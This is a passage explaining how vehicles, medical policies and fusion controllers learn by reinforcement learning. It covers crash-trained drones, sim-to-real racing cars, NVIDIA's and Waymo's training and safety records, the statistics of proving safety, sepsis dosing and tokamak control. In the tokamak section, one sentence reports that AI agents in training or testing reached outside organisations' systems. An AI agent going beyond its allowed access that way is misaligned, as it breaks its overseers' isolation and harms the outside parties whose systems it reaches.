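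This is supervised learning, not RL, because the network learns from a label on each picture, not a reward. To steer, the program gives the network the left part, the right part and the whole of the camera picture. If the whole picture looks safe, the drone flies forward and veers towards the safer side. Otherwise it stops and turns until the way ahead looks clear.

Gandhi and colleagues compared the drone with a method that estimates depth from the camera image and with people who saw only that image. The table gives the average distance flown before a collision over five flights in each place.

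| Place | Trained on crashes | Depth estimates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 28 metres | 3 metres | 84 metres |
| Office floor (used in training) | 54 metres | 14 metres | 100 metres |
| Building entrance (used in training) | 42 metres | 13 metres | 120 metres |
| Corridors with right-angled turns | 22 metres | 12 metres | 71 metres |
| Narrow hallway | 115 metres | 25 metres | 96 metres |
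| Narrow hallway with chairs | 87 metres | 26 metres | 69 metres |

The crash-trained drone outperformed the depth method in every environment, and it outperformed human pilots in the narrow hallway, both with and without chairs. The depth method often classified glass as open space, whereas the crash-trained drone had flown into glass during training. Yet even after 11,500 crashes, its flights averaged only 22 to 115 metres.

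The paper doesn't report repair costs, but it describes the hulls as cheap and the cost of a crash as negligible. If each crash cost $50,000, like each fall in the earlier example of three teams, 11,500 crashes would cost $575 million.

The total doesn't show how many crashes a drone needs, because the researchers were trying to crash it. Later work suggests that a drone learns more from distances to obstacles, which also capture near misses, than from crashes. A survey, *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), describes a drone that learned from pictures labelled with the distance to the nearest obstacle in three directions. It flew 1.7 times as long without a collision as the crash-trained drone, and 4.6 times as long as one that copied an expert pilot. The crash-trained drone therefore flew longer than the one that copied the pilot.

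### Small cars that practise on a track

One-tenth-scale model cars can also survive crashes. In *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023), one such car used a camera to practise laps by itself. When the car hit something or got stuck, a simple script turned its wheels at random and backed it up a short way. It learned to race in under 20 minutes on most courses, with its speed capped at 3.5 metres per second indoors and 4.5 outdoors.

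The car's image network had trained on another robot's slow drives, and a person had driven the car round the course once at low speed. On one indoor course, the car had a median of 0 collisions over its last five laps. The median was 12 for a car without the slow lap and 3 for a car that received its position instead of camera pictures. Stachowicz and colleagues explain that a car that knows only its position has to hit each object to learn where that object is, much like the table learner on the mountain road, whereas a car with a camera can use the fact that obstacles look similar wherever they stand. They don't report the total number of collisions in training.

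A conventional controller can do the safety driver's job. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025), a team led from ETH Zurich let an RL program make small corrections to a controller that already drove well. When the car crossed the track boundary or pointed too far from the planned line, the controller took over and brought it back. After 20 to 33 minutes on one battery, the car's best lap took 9.3 seconds, compared with 10.4 for the controller alone. A program that learned all the steering itself needed 82 minutes to beat the controller.

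The learned policy drove faster than the controller but less reliably. In every set-up, the controller completed 20 laps without leaving the track, while the learned policy left the track up to five times before completing 20 clean laps. On a track not used in training, two of three trained policies were so unstable that the researchers stopped the test.

Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, worked on this weakness. They dropped the automatic takeover because it did not detect when the car was sliding sideways while still pointing along the track. Instead, a person held down a button while the car drove, and the program lost points whenever the person let go. The car practised on four tracks and then moved to a fifth with 30 to 39 per cent less grip. After 15 minutes there, all three trained policies beat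 the conventional controller.

Those 15 minutes don't include the earlier practice. By the end of the fourth track, the car had stored about 200,000 transitions, or 2.8 hours of driving at 20 per second. It also needed to keep some of those transitions. When the researchers cleared its memory before the fifth track, the car soon drove like a beginner again.

Collecting practice on a physical car is slow. Hildisch and colleagues got at most 19,000 transitions from one battery, while Gigaflow generates that many in less than a fiftieth of a second.

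### Crashing in simulation and driving on hardware

If crashing a real vehicle is too expensive or practising on one is too slow, a policy can train in a simulator before being transferred to the vehicle. It is then subject to the sim-to-real gap, which Hildisch and colleagues attribute to inaccurate physics, sensor noise, delays and unpredictable surroundings.

Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with PPO for 100 million steps on a simulated racetrack with 15 other cars. One policy drove in the same direction as the other cars and another drove against them. The best versions came after 40 million and 60 million steps. The researchers put these versions on a tenth-scale car without retraining and sent another model car towards it at 1 metre per second at a crossing,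 ten times from each direction.

The policy trained against the traffic avoided 8 of 10 collisions from the right, 7 of 10 from the left and 6 of 10 head-on. A conventional planner avoided 7, 6 and 1. The learned policy's one-trial advantage on each side could easily be chance. Its head-on advantage is more convincing, but it still hit an oncoming car in 4 of 10 trials at walking pace.

This policy built on an earlier racing policy for which the team did count the crashes in training. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues, 2026), the simulated car crashed 15,747 times in 20 million steps, over 48 hours of computing. That is the same order of magnitude as LeCun's 10,000, although this car was learning to race at the limit of its grip. The finished policy drove a physical model car round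 unfamiliar tracks 12 per cent faster than a human driver.

Earlier racing policies often swerved from side to side when researchers moved them to physical cars. Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, which let the front wheels jump from full left to full right in a single step. A real steering motor needs time to turn the wheels, and such a sudden reversal unsettles the car. Swerving did not reduce the reward in the simulator, so the policy did not learn to avoid it. The team subtracted 2 points from the reward for each such jump and reports that this stopped the swerving on the physical car without slowing the simulated one.

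### Randomising the simulator

That penalty works because the researchers knew which error the policy was exploiting. Domain randomisation is a remedy for errors that nobody has identified. The simulator draws new values for properties such as grip, weight and steering delay in each episode, and the policy has to do well on average over all of them:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

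Here $\xi$ stands for the simulated properties, $P$ for the range from which the simulator draws them and $J$ for the reward that policy $\theta$ collects. If the physical car's properties fall within that range, the policy has already trained on a similar car.

Varying the tyres' grip during training makes a policy safer but can also make it too cautious. The highest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius $R$ is roughly $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and floor and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Hildisch and colleagues measured friction of 1.01 with one set of tyres and 0.75 with another, which gives limits of 4.5 and 3.8 metres per second in a bend of 2 metres' radius. A policy trained only with the better tyres will slide off on the worse ones. A policy trained with both, but unable to tell which it has, must take the bend at 3.8 metres per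 second to be safe, which wastes the grip of the better tyres. Siegert and colleagues cite this excess caution as a reason for training on the physical car.

Results with randomisation are mixed. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, used it to transfer controlled skidding from simulation to a tenth-scale car, which could hold a drift in a circle and switch direction. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) describes an earlier policy, trained with randomisation and a model of the car's motors, that beat an expert human driver of radio-controlled cars without further training. Siegert and colleagues fitted their simulator's tyre model to measurements from the physical car, but none of the policies they trained in simulation worked on the car.

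Researchers can also build the simulator from real driving data. For *Verti-WM* (2026), a team trained a world model on data from a small off-road vehicle, then trained a policy inside it. The policy completed four of five physical runs, compared with two of five for a policy transferred directly from simulation, but it drove more slowly. Five runs each are too few to be sure it was better.

### From a model car to a street

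In these trials, physical vehicles learned to follow a track in minutes or hours, with few crashes or crashes that did little damage. Model-free learning therefore does not require LeCun's thousands of falls. But the vehicles had help from a slow lap, a working controller or a person ready to take over, and they practised where mistakes were harmless.

A street offers much less protection. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour has 75 times the kinetic energy of Wayve's Twizy at 10, and the safety driver has a fifth of the time to react over the same distance. None of the cars that learned on the road or track had to negotiate with other traffic. The collision tests did include another vehicle, but only a single model car on a collision course, which is much simpler to handle than a busy junction.

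The tests were also far too short to measure safety on public roads. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher, a car would have to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a police-reported crash. At 50 kilometres an hour, that would take one car almost six years of non-stop driving.

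## What developers of deployed systems do, in driving and in other safety-critical fields

Wayve could let its small car learn on a private road because the car was slow and the road was empty. Companies that build cars for busy streets move the trial and error into a simulator and start it only after other training. In the method developers described in 2026, a network first learns to copy recorded driving, then practises with RL. By then it can already stay on the road, so it should avoid most of the early falls in LeCun's example.

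### How NVIDIA trains a driving network

The chip maker NVIDIA offers its driving model, data and simulator to other developers, which makes its method unusually easy to follow. The model, Alpamayo 1, has 10 billion parameters. It turns camera images into a path for the car and a written reason for it, such as moving left to keep clear of construction cones. The data set contains 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries, cut into 20-second clips.

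Developers train most models of this kind in "open loop". The model predicts a path for a recorded situation, and training moves the prediction closer to the path the recorded car took. The next picture always comes from the recording, so it never shows where the model's mistakes would have led. In "closed loop", the car goes where the model steers it, and the next picture changes accordingly. NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, provides closed-loop driving in about 900 scenes reconstructed from recordings, totaling only five hours of driving.

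A second tool, AlpaGym, runs RL inside AlpaSim. NVIDIA's guide to it starts from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of the model, and suggests this as a first reward:

$$R = \text{progress} - 10\,C - 5\,O - 0.01\,d$$

Here $C$ indicates a collision, $O$ indicates leaving the road, and $d$ is the distance from the recorded path. The last term weakly encourages the car to follow what the recorded driver did.

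AlpaGym's default algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without a critic like Gigaflow's. The model drives the same scene several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

The table shows an invented group of four attempts, leaving out the small distance term and counting full progress as 1 point.

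| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the scene | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Finishes, but more slowly | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Hits a car near the end | −9.1 | −1.52 |
| Finishes after leaving the road | −4.0 | −0.28 |

The update makes the actions in the first two attempts more likely and those in the collision much less likely. But once the model crashes only once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99 per cent of groups of eight contain no crash, and GRPO compares safe drives only with each other. If four safe attempts score 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, dividing by their small standard deviation gives the slowest an advantage of −1.34, almost as low as the collision's in the table. Standard GRPO therefore trains a good driver mostly to make slightly more progress, unless the developers choose scenes that still cause crashes.

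NVIDIA's crash penalty, like Gigaflow's, is far smaller than it would need to be under Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument. NVIDIA describes the reward as deliberately simple and advises engineers to add terms for the failures they see in videos of the simulated drives. The company also uses an alternative to ordinary RL called RoaD, which trains the model to copy its better simulated drives. NVIDIA describes RoaD as far more data-efficient.

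### Waymo's generated floods and elephants

Waymo describes its training in more general terms. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its early cars used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single foundation model underlying three systems: the Driver, which controls the car; the Simulator, which creates situations for it; and the Critic, which looks for poor driving. Large teacher models train smaller student models, as in the research systems that learned to drive before learning to see. The Driver keeps improving through the exchange between the Simulator and the Critic, which Waymo calls an "inner learning loop".

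Waymo doesn't rely on one network that turns images straight into steering, arguing that engineers can't easily see how such a network reaches its decisions (Waymo, 2026). Its own model also outputs signals for checking the planned path. This check resembles the shields in the motorway experiments.

A simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes can only include hazards that somebody has recorded. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes instead. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that had learned how the world looks and moves from a huge collection of videos. Engineers can describe a situation in words, move the other road users or change what the car does, and the model produces matching camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser light). Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way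 and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

According to Waymo, the model also stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, where reconstructed scenes tend to break down. This matters for RL because a learner has to see the results of actions that no recorded driver took. To teach a car to handle a flood, however, the simulator also has to get the consequences right, including how deep the water is and when it lifts the car. The announcement covers only what the sensors would see.

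The announcement doesn't specify how many of Waymo's billions of simulated miles were for training and how many were for testing, whether Waymo used the generated scenes for RL, or how often the simulated cars crashed. The number in LeCun's claim is therefore unknown for the best-known driverless cars on the road.

### Waymo's record on city streets

The finished system's crashes are much better documented. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with an estimate of human drivers' crashes on similar streets.

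| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo or the human driver's car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. The figures include crashes that other people caused.

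Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rates from police records in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most. They also raise the human injury rate because drivers don't report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. They don't raise the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so this correction can't explain the 95 per cent difference.

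Waymo's own staff developed most of the method, partly in peer-reviewed papers. The crash data come from reports that every operator of driverless cars must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes the files that outsiders need to repeat the calculation. A separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which showed Waymo's crash rate per mile falling.

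Waymo's percentage reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human rate used for comparison. The estimated human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is almost the same in both cities. Its reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix. The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

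A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat than the human average. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. Even so, the difference from the human average is too large for chance to explain, and only an enormous error in the human estimate could reverse it. Waymo's record is strong evidence that a company can train a car to avoid most injury crashes on city streets without first letting it injure people at a beginner's rate.

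### Hazards the cars handled badly

The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Its cars made some of their most worrying mistakes of 2026 on freeways.

The first recall of the year covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles and concerned flooded roads. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The Washington Times (2026) adds that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Waymo first responded by keeping cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

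Waymo's simulator could already generate flooded streets two months before the San Antonio incident, and the car noticed the hazard there, but it responded wrongly. The system apparently treated deep water on a fast road like a puddle, for which slowing down is a sensible response.

A second recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo updated the software to correct both faults, and its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

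The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The state banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 events in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November and a recall of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo has temporarily taken all its driverless cars off freeways.

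Waymo's handling of school buses followed a similar pattern. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from December 2025, describes a software update to address this. The software had favoured moving to avoid holding up other vehicles, and the update changed that priority. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after the update. NHTSA is investigating whether the update was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

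None of this shows that RL caused the mistakes. An engineer may have written the wrong priority into a rule or a reward, or the network may have learned it from recorded drivers, and the recall reports don't show which happened. They do show that some of the remaining errors involve ordinary hazards, such as roadworks and school buses, which developers can anticipate without generating rare scenarios like tornadoes.

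Waymo reported no collisions in the November freeway events or in the school-bus cases covered by the 2025 recall. Without collisions, such errors are hard to learn from. A reward like the one in NVIDIA's guide would score a fast, collision-free drive through a closed lane as almost a complete success, with only a small penalty for leaving the recorded path. The same drive could kill workers if any were in the lane. A learner can discover that danger from crashes only if someone thinks to put people behind the cones in the simulator and they appear there often enough.

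### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

Engineers who want to prove that a car rarely kills people face the same shortage of events as a learner that rarely crashes. Suppose that a car has a fatal crash with probability $p$ in each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If this probability is below 5 per cent and the car still completes the distance safely, engineers can reject that value of $p$ with 95 per cent confidence. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives $pn = 2.996$, or

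$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied it to the death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By this rule, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to do that.

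Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach the required 275 million, and its fleet now covers about 50 million miles every three months. But the rule applies only to a record without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. If fatal crashes caused by other drivers count, as they do in Waymo's comparison, a single one raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has driven too little to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

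The rule of three shows only that a car is probably no worse than the average driver. Estimating its death rate to within 20 per cent requires data on about 96 deaths, because $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the Waymo fleet 44 years at its present pace. A safer car would need longer, since it would drive more miles per death.

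Two of the assumptions fit a robotaxi fleet badly. The calculation assumes that one unchanging driver drove all the miles, but Waymo adds together miles from many versions of its software, and a new version might behave differently from its first day. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but cars that run the same software can make the same error. Seven cars entered the same kind of closed lane on one day in May for this reason. A fleet can drive safely for years and then have many accidents close together when it meets a situation that its software handles wrongly.

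Waymo therefore doesn't wait for road statistics before it releases a new version. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes 12 criteria the system has to meet before a major software update or a move to a new city.

### Making dangerous encounters more common

Developers can test with fewer miles by skipping the uneventful ones. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to react. Because this test covers only situations in which people crashed, it can't reveal mistakes that human drivers rarely make, such as driving on between traffic cones.

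Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023) went further in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding cars to create dangerous situations, then corrected the results for having made danger more common. The correction is called importance sampling:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

$C_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. $P(x_i)$ is the probability of encounter $x_i$ in normal traffic, and $Q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test.

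Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 ordinary drives, and that the tested car crashes in 1 per cent of these cases. The tested car then crashes once in a million drives, and testers would need about 96 million drives to measure that rate to within 20 per cent. If they make the simulated traffic cut in on one drive in ten, the car crashes once in 1,000 drives. They then count each crash as a thousandth of a crash, because cutting in is 1,000 times as common as in ordinary driving. The estimate is still one in a million, but testers need only about 96,000 drives to reach it with the same precision.

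In real traffic, surrounding cars have far more choices than whether to cut in, and Feng and colleagues used RL to find the dangerous ones. The cars learn nothing about causing a crash from most moments, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. Gigaflow's filter discards routine driving for a similar reason, but Feng and colleagues' learner tries to cause crashes so that the researchers can measure another vehicle's driving.

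The researchers tested a real automated car on physical tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They report that this method produced the same estimates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. If the same speedup applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, the distance would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

That result would be correct only if the model of normal traffic is right, because an error in $P$ changes the estimate by the same factor. If drivers cut in twice as often as the model predicts, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate. The test also has to include every kind of dangerous encounter. The estimate leaves out any encounter with a probability of zero in $Q$, however many tests the researchers run. Feng and colleagues varied the behaviour of other vehicles, so their method as published would not have revealed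 that a car drives into floods.

A more modest approach combines road tests with simulation. NVIDIA runs simulated versions of its road tests and uses the agreement between the two to remove some of the random variation from the road results. It reports reducing the variance by up to 83 per cent, which is equivalent to driving about six times as far. Even with that reduction, measuring a death rate precisely would take billions of miles of driving.

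### Learning from patients whom someone else treated

Feng and colleagues could choose how often their simulated cars did something dangerous. Medical researchers can't let a program try doses on critically ill patients, so they have to learn from whatever doctors have already done.

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues (2018) did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. The researchers divided the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions into four-hour steps. They sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups and the treatments into 25 combinations of doses, which gave them a table like the one for the mountain road. They set the reward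 at 100 points if the patient survived and minus 100 if the patient died.

Nobody could test the resulting policy by treating patients with it. Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate from the records how patients would have fared, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. One common method is the weighting that Feng and colleagues used, applied to a whole series of decisions:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

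$R_i$ is the result for patient $i$, $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and $b$ is the probability that a doctor would. Patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice get more weight. If the policy always recommends one specific dose, a patient who received any other dose at any step gets zero weight.

Over three days there are 18 decisions. Even if doctors gave the recommended dose 70 per cent of the time, only 0.16 per cent of patients, or about 28 out of 17,000, would have received it at all 18 steps. Researchers can give other doses a small probability under the policy, but then a few patients may have most of the weight in the estimate. If one of 1,000 patients has a weight of 100 and the others have 0.1 each, the estimate is about as reliable as one from 4 equally weighted patients.

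Komorowski and colleagues estimated that their policy would do better than doctors had. In a second set of about 79,000 admissions, they also found that the death rate was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its advice. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Omer Gottesman and colleagues explained why such results can mislead. Doctors choose doses partly by how ill a patient looks, and the records don't contain everything they see. A policy that never gave drugs would also match the treatment of many patients who survived, because doctors give no drugs to people who aren't very ill.

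The table is also unreliable for rare treatments. If doctors withheld a drug from only two very sick patients and both lived, withholding it would get a perfect score. World models make the same kind of error, but crashes in simulation can correct it, whereas hospitals have no simulated patient accurate enough for that.

Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) later used RL for a narrower question, when to start vasopressin, a second drug that some patients with septic shock receive. Their policy would have given it to 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. In records from other hospitals, patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had about 19 per cent lower odds of dying. Treatment matches a policy's advice for far more patients when there is one decision rather than 18. Hidden differences between the patients could still explain the result, and ruling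 them out would take a randomised trial.

A few programs have treated patients under supervision. In a 2023 trial by Guangyu Wang and colleagues, an RL program that had learned from hospital records proposed insulin doses for 16 people with type 2 diabetes, and doctors checked its proposals. The patients' average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that the program did better than the doctors alone would have.

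### A plasma that learned its shape in a simulator

Fusion researchers have an advantage over doctors because equations describe a plasma much better than they describe a patient. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold an extremely hot plasma away from its walls. Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center (2022) trained a policy to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne by adjusting their voltages 10,000 times a second.

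The policy learned entirely in a simulator, with a reward that measured how closely the plasma kept to the desired shape, position and current. To reduce the reward for exploiting the simulator's errors, the researchers used domain randomisation and penalised the policy for entering conditions in which they knew the simulator was unreliable. The policy then controlled the real plasma without further training and produced several shapes, including two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

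The simulator had no connection to the coils during training, so a bad policy could not damage anything. Software agents aren't always isolated in this way. In 2026, AI companies reported several cases in which agents in training or testing reached the systems of outside organisations.

When the equations are less reliable, fusion researchers also use data from past experiments. Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict tearing instabilities, which can break up a plasma's magnetic structure and end the experiment. The network learned from past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict these instabilities up to 300 milliseconds ahead. An RL policy then learned to keep the pressure high while keeping the predicted risk low, and it did both in tests on the machine. Lipton and colleagues' fear model is similar, but Seo and colleagues could train their network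 on instabilities from years of earlier experiments.

These researchers could also test their policies directly on the machine, because an experiment lasts only seconds and a failure on a tokamak of this size usually ruins only that one attempt. A larger tokamak stores more energy, and losing control of its plasma can damage the walls. In October 2025 Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would develop control methods for SPARC, a more powerful tokamak then under construction. There were no past SPARC experiments to learn from, so they began with a simulator.
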